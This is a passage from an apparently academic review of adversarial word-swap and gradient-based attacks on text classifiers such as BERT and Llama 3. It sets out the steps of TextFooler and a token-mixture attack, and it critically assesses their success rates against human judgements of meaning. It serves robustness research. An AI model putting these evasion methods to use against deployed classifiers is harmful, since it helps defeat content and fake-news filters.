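4. Keep only the candidates with the same part of speech.
5. Put each candidate into the text. A separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the texts before and after the swap into vectors. Reject the candidate if the cosine similarity of these vectors is not above a threshold.
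6. Query the classifier with the remaining candidates. If any of them causes an error, return the one with the highest sentence similarity and stop.
7. Otherwise, keep the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct class, provided it lowers it at all, and go on to the next word. If the words run out, the attack has failed.

Jin and colleagues call their sentence similarity threshold ε, but it is a minimum, so raising it makes the attack weaker. Their description compares each candidate with the original text, while their pseudocode compares it with the text as already altered. Under the pseudocode's rule, every swap in a series could pass the check even if the final text was very different from the original.

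The table gives their results for BERT, a Google language model that they trained further for each task. They attacked 1,000 texts per dataset.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Sentence similarity | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, single sentences from film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 0.65 | 166 |
| IMDB, whole film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.86 | 1,134 |
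| Yelp, reviews of businesses | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 0.74 | 827 |
| AG News, topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 0.57 | 357 |
| Fake News, real or fake articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 | 4,403 |

On IMDB the attack changed about 13 words per review and had a success rate of 85.0%. The accuracy of an LSTM, an older kind of network, fell from 89.8% to 0.3% on the same task with 5.1% of the words changed.

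Much of the attack's effect comes from how it ranks words. When the group changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG News. The fake-news figure combines two classes with very different results. The attack could easily make the classifier label a real article as fake, but it was much harder to make it label a fake article as real, which is what anyone spreading fake news would need.

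### Optimising over mixtures of tokens

TextFooler fixes one word at a time. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, adjust every position at once. Their attack gives each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and feeds the network the matching average of the embeddings,

$$e(\pi) = \sum_j \pi_j\, e_j.$$

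If one position is 90% "good" and 10% "odd", its embedding is (0.92, 0.03). Like PGD's (0.9, 0.1), this point is not a word, but we can get back to text by using the probabilities to draw a whole token for each position. Nine draws in ten would give "good" and one would give "odd".

During the search, the attack uses a method called Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the probabilities and sharpens them. This keeps each draw close to a single token while still letting the gradient through. The attack then minimises a sum of three terms.

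- A margin loss, which reaches zero when the classifier makes an error by a chosen margin.
- A fluency penalty, which is high if a language model finds the text improbable.
- A similarity penalty, which compares the tokens of the new text with those of the original in context.

After 100 optimisation steps, the attack samples up to 100 texts and stops at the first one that the classifier gets wrong. It can replace tokens but not insert or delete them. It also has to test the final text on the classifier, which may split the text into different tokens. For example, the attack might produce the tokens "jui" and "cy", but the classifier splits "juicy" into "juic" and "y". This happened to about 2% of tokens, and the reported accuracies account for it.

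Guo and colleagues' attack lowered BERT's accuracy to 2.5% on AG News and 3.0% on IMDB, compared with 12.6% and 13.6% under TextFooler. The comparison is uneven because TextFooler has no access to gradients, so they also optimised their texts on another language model, GPT-2, and tried them on BERT. These texts lowered BERT's accuracy on AG News to 8.8%, with 107 queries per text instead of TextFooler's 357, although this count leaves out the computation on GPT-2.

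Some of the published examples may not be classifier errors. In one, the attack changes a report on the European Commission and talks with Turkey into one about the "eurozone Union" and talks with Barcelona, and the classifier's answer changes from world news to business. In another, where the classifier must judge whether one sentence follows from another, the attack changes "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", which can change the correct answer. The fluency and similarity penalties do not prevent this, because each is one term in a sum and a large enough gain in another term can outweigh it.

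### What replaces epsilon

When ε is small, a tester can assume that perturbing an image does not change its true class. Text has several substitutes for ε, but none supports that assumption as well as ε does for images.

| Measure | What it limits | An example of how it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | characters inserted, deleted or replaced | "good" is two edits from "odd" but four from "fine" |
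| Share of words changed | words that differ from the original | adding "not" changes one word and can reverse a review |
| Sentence similarity | distance between two vectors from an encoder | the encoder may rate a changed meaning as similar |
| Human judgement | texts that people label or read differently | the answer depends on the question, and people are slow |

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, suits misspellings best. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) turns it into a similarity score by dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1. Compared with "good", "odd" scores 0.5 and "fine" scores 0. The pair "call" and "ca||" also scores 0.5, although many readers wouldn't notice the difference.

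One can count edits in tokens or characters. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes both kinds of attack this way but uses only character edits, because it is hard to change whole tokens and preserve the meaning. It cites a group that found 56.5% of its own attacks changed the meaning. Some researchers allow only typos that hit a neighbouring key.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the possible requirements for altered text into four kinds: it should keep its meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, overlap closely with the original, and not look altered. An attacker may not need all four. A student who wants to get past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, while people who share a pirated document don't mind if it looks altered.

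### Attacks that broke their own rules

Morris and colleagues examined two published attacks in detail, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which breeds altered texts over many generations. Both were meant to preserve meaning and grammar and to look natural. Both failed. (Two attacks are not a survey, and the group chose them partly for their high success rates.)

Judges rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). In one sentence, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Judges also told real sentences from TextFooler's with 69.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for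 guessing.

The group then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its limits. They added the grammar checker and used human ratings to choose new minimum similarities, 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for sentences. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT.

| Dataset | Success, original limits | Success, strict limits | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
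| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

The minimum similarity for swapped words mattered most. Removing it raised the attack success rate on IMDB from 13.9% to 87.1%, while removing only the sentence threshold raised it to 45.0% and removing only the grammar check raised it to 15.0%. A success rate for a text attack is therefore as hard to interpret without these thresholds as one for an image attack is without ε. The word threshold in the original attack is uncertain, since Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5 and Jin and colleagues as 0.7.

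Different thresholds had also misled researchers about which attack was better. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's, but its limits were looser. Under TextFooler's own limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 95.0% of MR sentences and TextFooler's on 91.1%. Under the strict limits, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%, but GeneticAttack's search took 4,432 queries per sentence instead of 27.

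Morris and colleagues conclude that text classifiers are relatively robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. This holds for the swaps that pass their filters, but the filters probably reject some good synonyms, and they exclude paraphrases of whole sentences. Keeping the meaning is also a stricter requirement than keeping the label. If an attack changes the details of a positive review but the review is still positive, a classifier that now calls it negative has made an error.

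A larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), measured both by asking 378 people about more than 3,000 reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants chose a label different from the original for 28.14% of the altered reviews. But they also disagreed with the label of 11.22% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 points. Participants suspected that a computer had changed 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the unaltered ones.

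The attacks differed widely. People gave TextFooler's texts the original label 85.9% of the time, which isn't significantly different from the rate for unaltered texts, but they rated how well the texts preserved the meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. This fits the earlier studies, in which Jin and colleagues found 92% agreement on labels for MR and Morris's judges were unconvinced that the meaning was preserved. If 85.9% of TextFooler's successes against BERT on MR kept their label, its success rate would fall from 86.6% to about 74%, not to 10.6%.

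For two other attacks, BAE and CLARE, people chose the original label only 55.4% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, so many of the attacks' successes are probably not classifier errors.

Smaller checks on other tasks also found that attacks often changed a text's label or meaning. In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), only 59% of the financial sentences altered by one attack and 50% of those altered by another kept their original label. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) found that only 11% of altered texts kept their meaning when checked manually, although automatic similarity scores were far more favourable. This was partly because the automatic score averaged over sentences, so reversing the meaning of one sentence in a long text hardly lowered it.

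### Training on perturbed embeddings

Since an embedding can change by any amount, adversarial training works on embeddings much as it does on pixels. Miyato and colleagues moved the embeddings of a whole text a distance ε along the loss gradient and trained the network to keep its answer. They first rescaled the embeddings to a fixed average size, because otherwise the network could have made them so large that a change of size ε no longer mattered.

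A variant that also used unlabelled reviews reduced the error rate on ordinary IMDB reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. Using random noise instead of the gradient helped less. Miyato and colleagues offered the method only as a way to make classifiers more accurate, not as a defence, because a perturbed embedding "does not map to any word" and an attacker presumably doesn't have access to the embeddings.

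Ebrahimi and colleagues tested how much protection the method gives against real changes to text. They adapted it to characters and compared it with training on altered texts.

| Training | Error on unaltered articles | Success of the HotFlip attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| On perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| On character changes found without gradients | 8.60% | 95.63% |
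| On HotFlip's character changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on perturbed embeddings helped a little, and training on real character changes helped nearly three times as much. Even then, the attack succeeded on more than two thirds of articles, partly because it searched more thoroughly during testing than during training.

A robustness score from PGD on embeddings therefore cannot replace a test on text. The harmful point that PGD finds may not correspond to any text, just as an altered record in a table may be impossible. PGD may also miss an error that exists. A proof would be more useful, because a network that kept its answer throughout a region containing every permitted replacement would withstand all of those replacements. But if the region around "good" also contained "bad", the network would have to give both words the same label.

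Results conflict on whether training on word swaps makes a classifier more robust. Jin and colleagues added texts generated by TextFooler to BERT's training data for MR, and accuracy under a new attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds and found no significant change in robustness.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The BERT results are for a model from 2018, and many classifiers now use larger language models. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert attacked six models in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025), including Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Their baseline attack ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does, and takes replacements from WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms. The table shows four of the six models. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and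 DeBERTa is one of its successors.

| Model | IMDB success | IMDB text changed | IMDB queries | AG News success | AG News text changed | AG News queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 99% | 7% | 425 | 73% | 26% | 153 |
| DeBERTa | 70% | 7% | 303 | 78% | 28% | 154 |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 12% | 593 | 72% | 27% | 156 |
| Llama 3 | 98% | 7% | 430 | 67% | 28% | 155 |

Llama 3 was almost as easy to fool as DistilBERT on film reviews and only slightly harder on news. DeBERTa was the most robust of the four on reviews and the least robust on news, so its rank on one dataset would not have predicted its rank on the other.

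The attack could change any number of words, and nobody checked whether people would still give the altered texts their original labels. On AG News, it changed more than a quarter of the text, and the average sentence similarity for Llama 3 was 0.72. The strict limits had cut TextFooler's success on IMDB from 85.0% to 13.9%, so it would be unwise to read Llama 3's 98% as the share of reviews it can be made to misclassify. Belde and colleagues mainly wanted to save queries. They found the most important sentence before looking for words within it, which cut the queries for DistilBERT on IMDB from 425 to 362, with success still at 98%.

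*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) tested models with up to 2.7 billion parameters and averaged the success rates of two attacks, TextFooler and A2T. On a political-bias task, the average success rate against BERT was 47.0%. BERT-large, which has three times as many parameters, was no more robust, at 50.0%. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) likewise found, across several classification tasks, that larger models are not consistently more robust unless their developers train them for safety.

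*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes the newest word-swap attack. It breeds altered texts as GeneticAttack does, but chooses replacements that fit the surrounding words instead of synonyms of the original. In the best case, it cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6%. But it also changed almost twice as many words as BAE and set no minimum similarity to the original text. Both "good" and "bad" fit after "the acting was", so, as with earlier attacks, some of the gain may come from reviews whose sentiment really changed. Comparing the two attacks under the same limits, with people labelling the altered reviews, would settle this.

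Developers can also use a language model as a classifier by describing the classes in the prompt, without further training. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) found that preset typos and synonym swaps hardly ever changed the answers of two such models, while rewrites adapted to each text often did.

Other studies apply random changes, which measure resistance to ordinary mistakes rather than to an attacker. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests how well 41 models work out what a user wants from a short request. Among the 28 with reasonable accuracy, typos did the most damage. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model on clean requests, at 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy almost nine times as much as they lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's. Swapping random words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average.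 Changing everything to lower case changed accuracy by 0.0 points for all 28 models, probably because the requests were already in lower case.

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a language model graded students' answers that had been randomly edited. Synonym substitutions reduced its reliability more than typos or scanning errors did, while paraphrases made little difference. The synonyms sometimes changed an answer's meaning or broke its grammar, and the model then marked the answer as wrong. That mark may have been correct when the meaning had changed.
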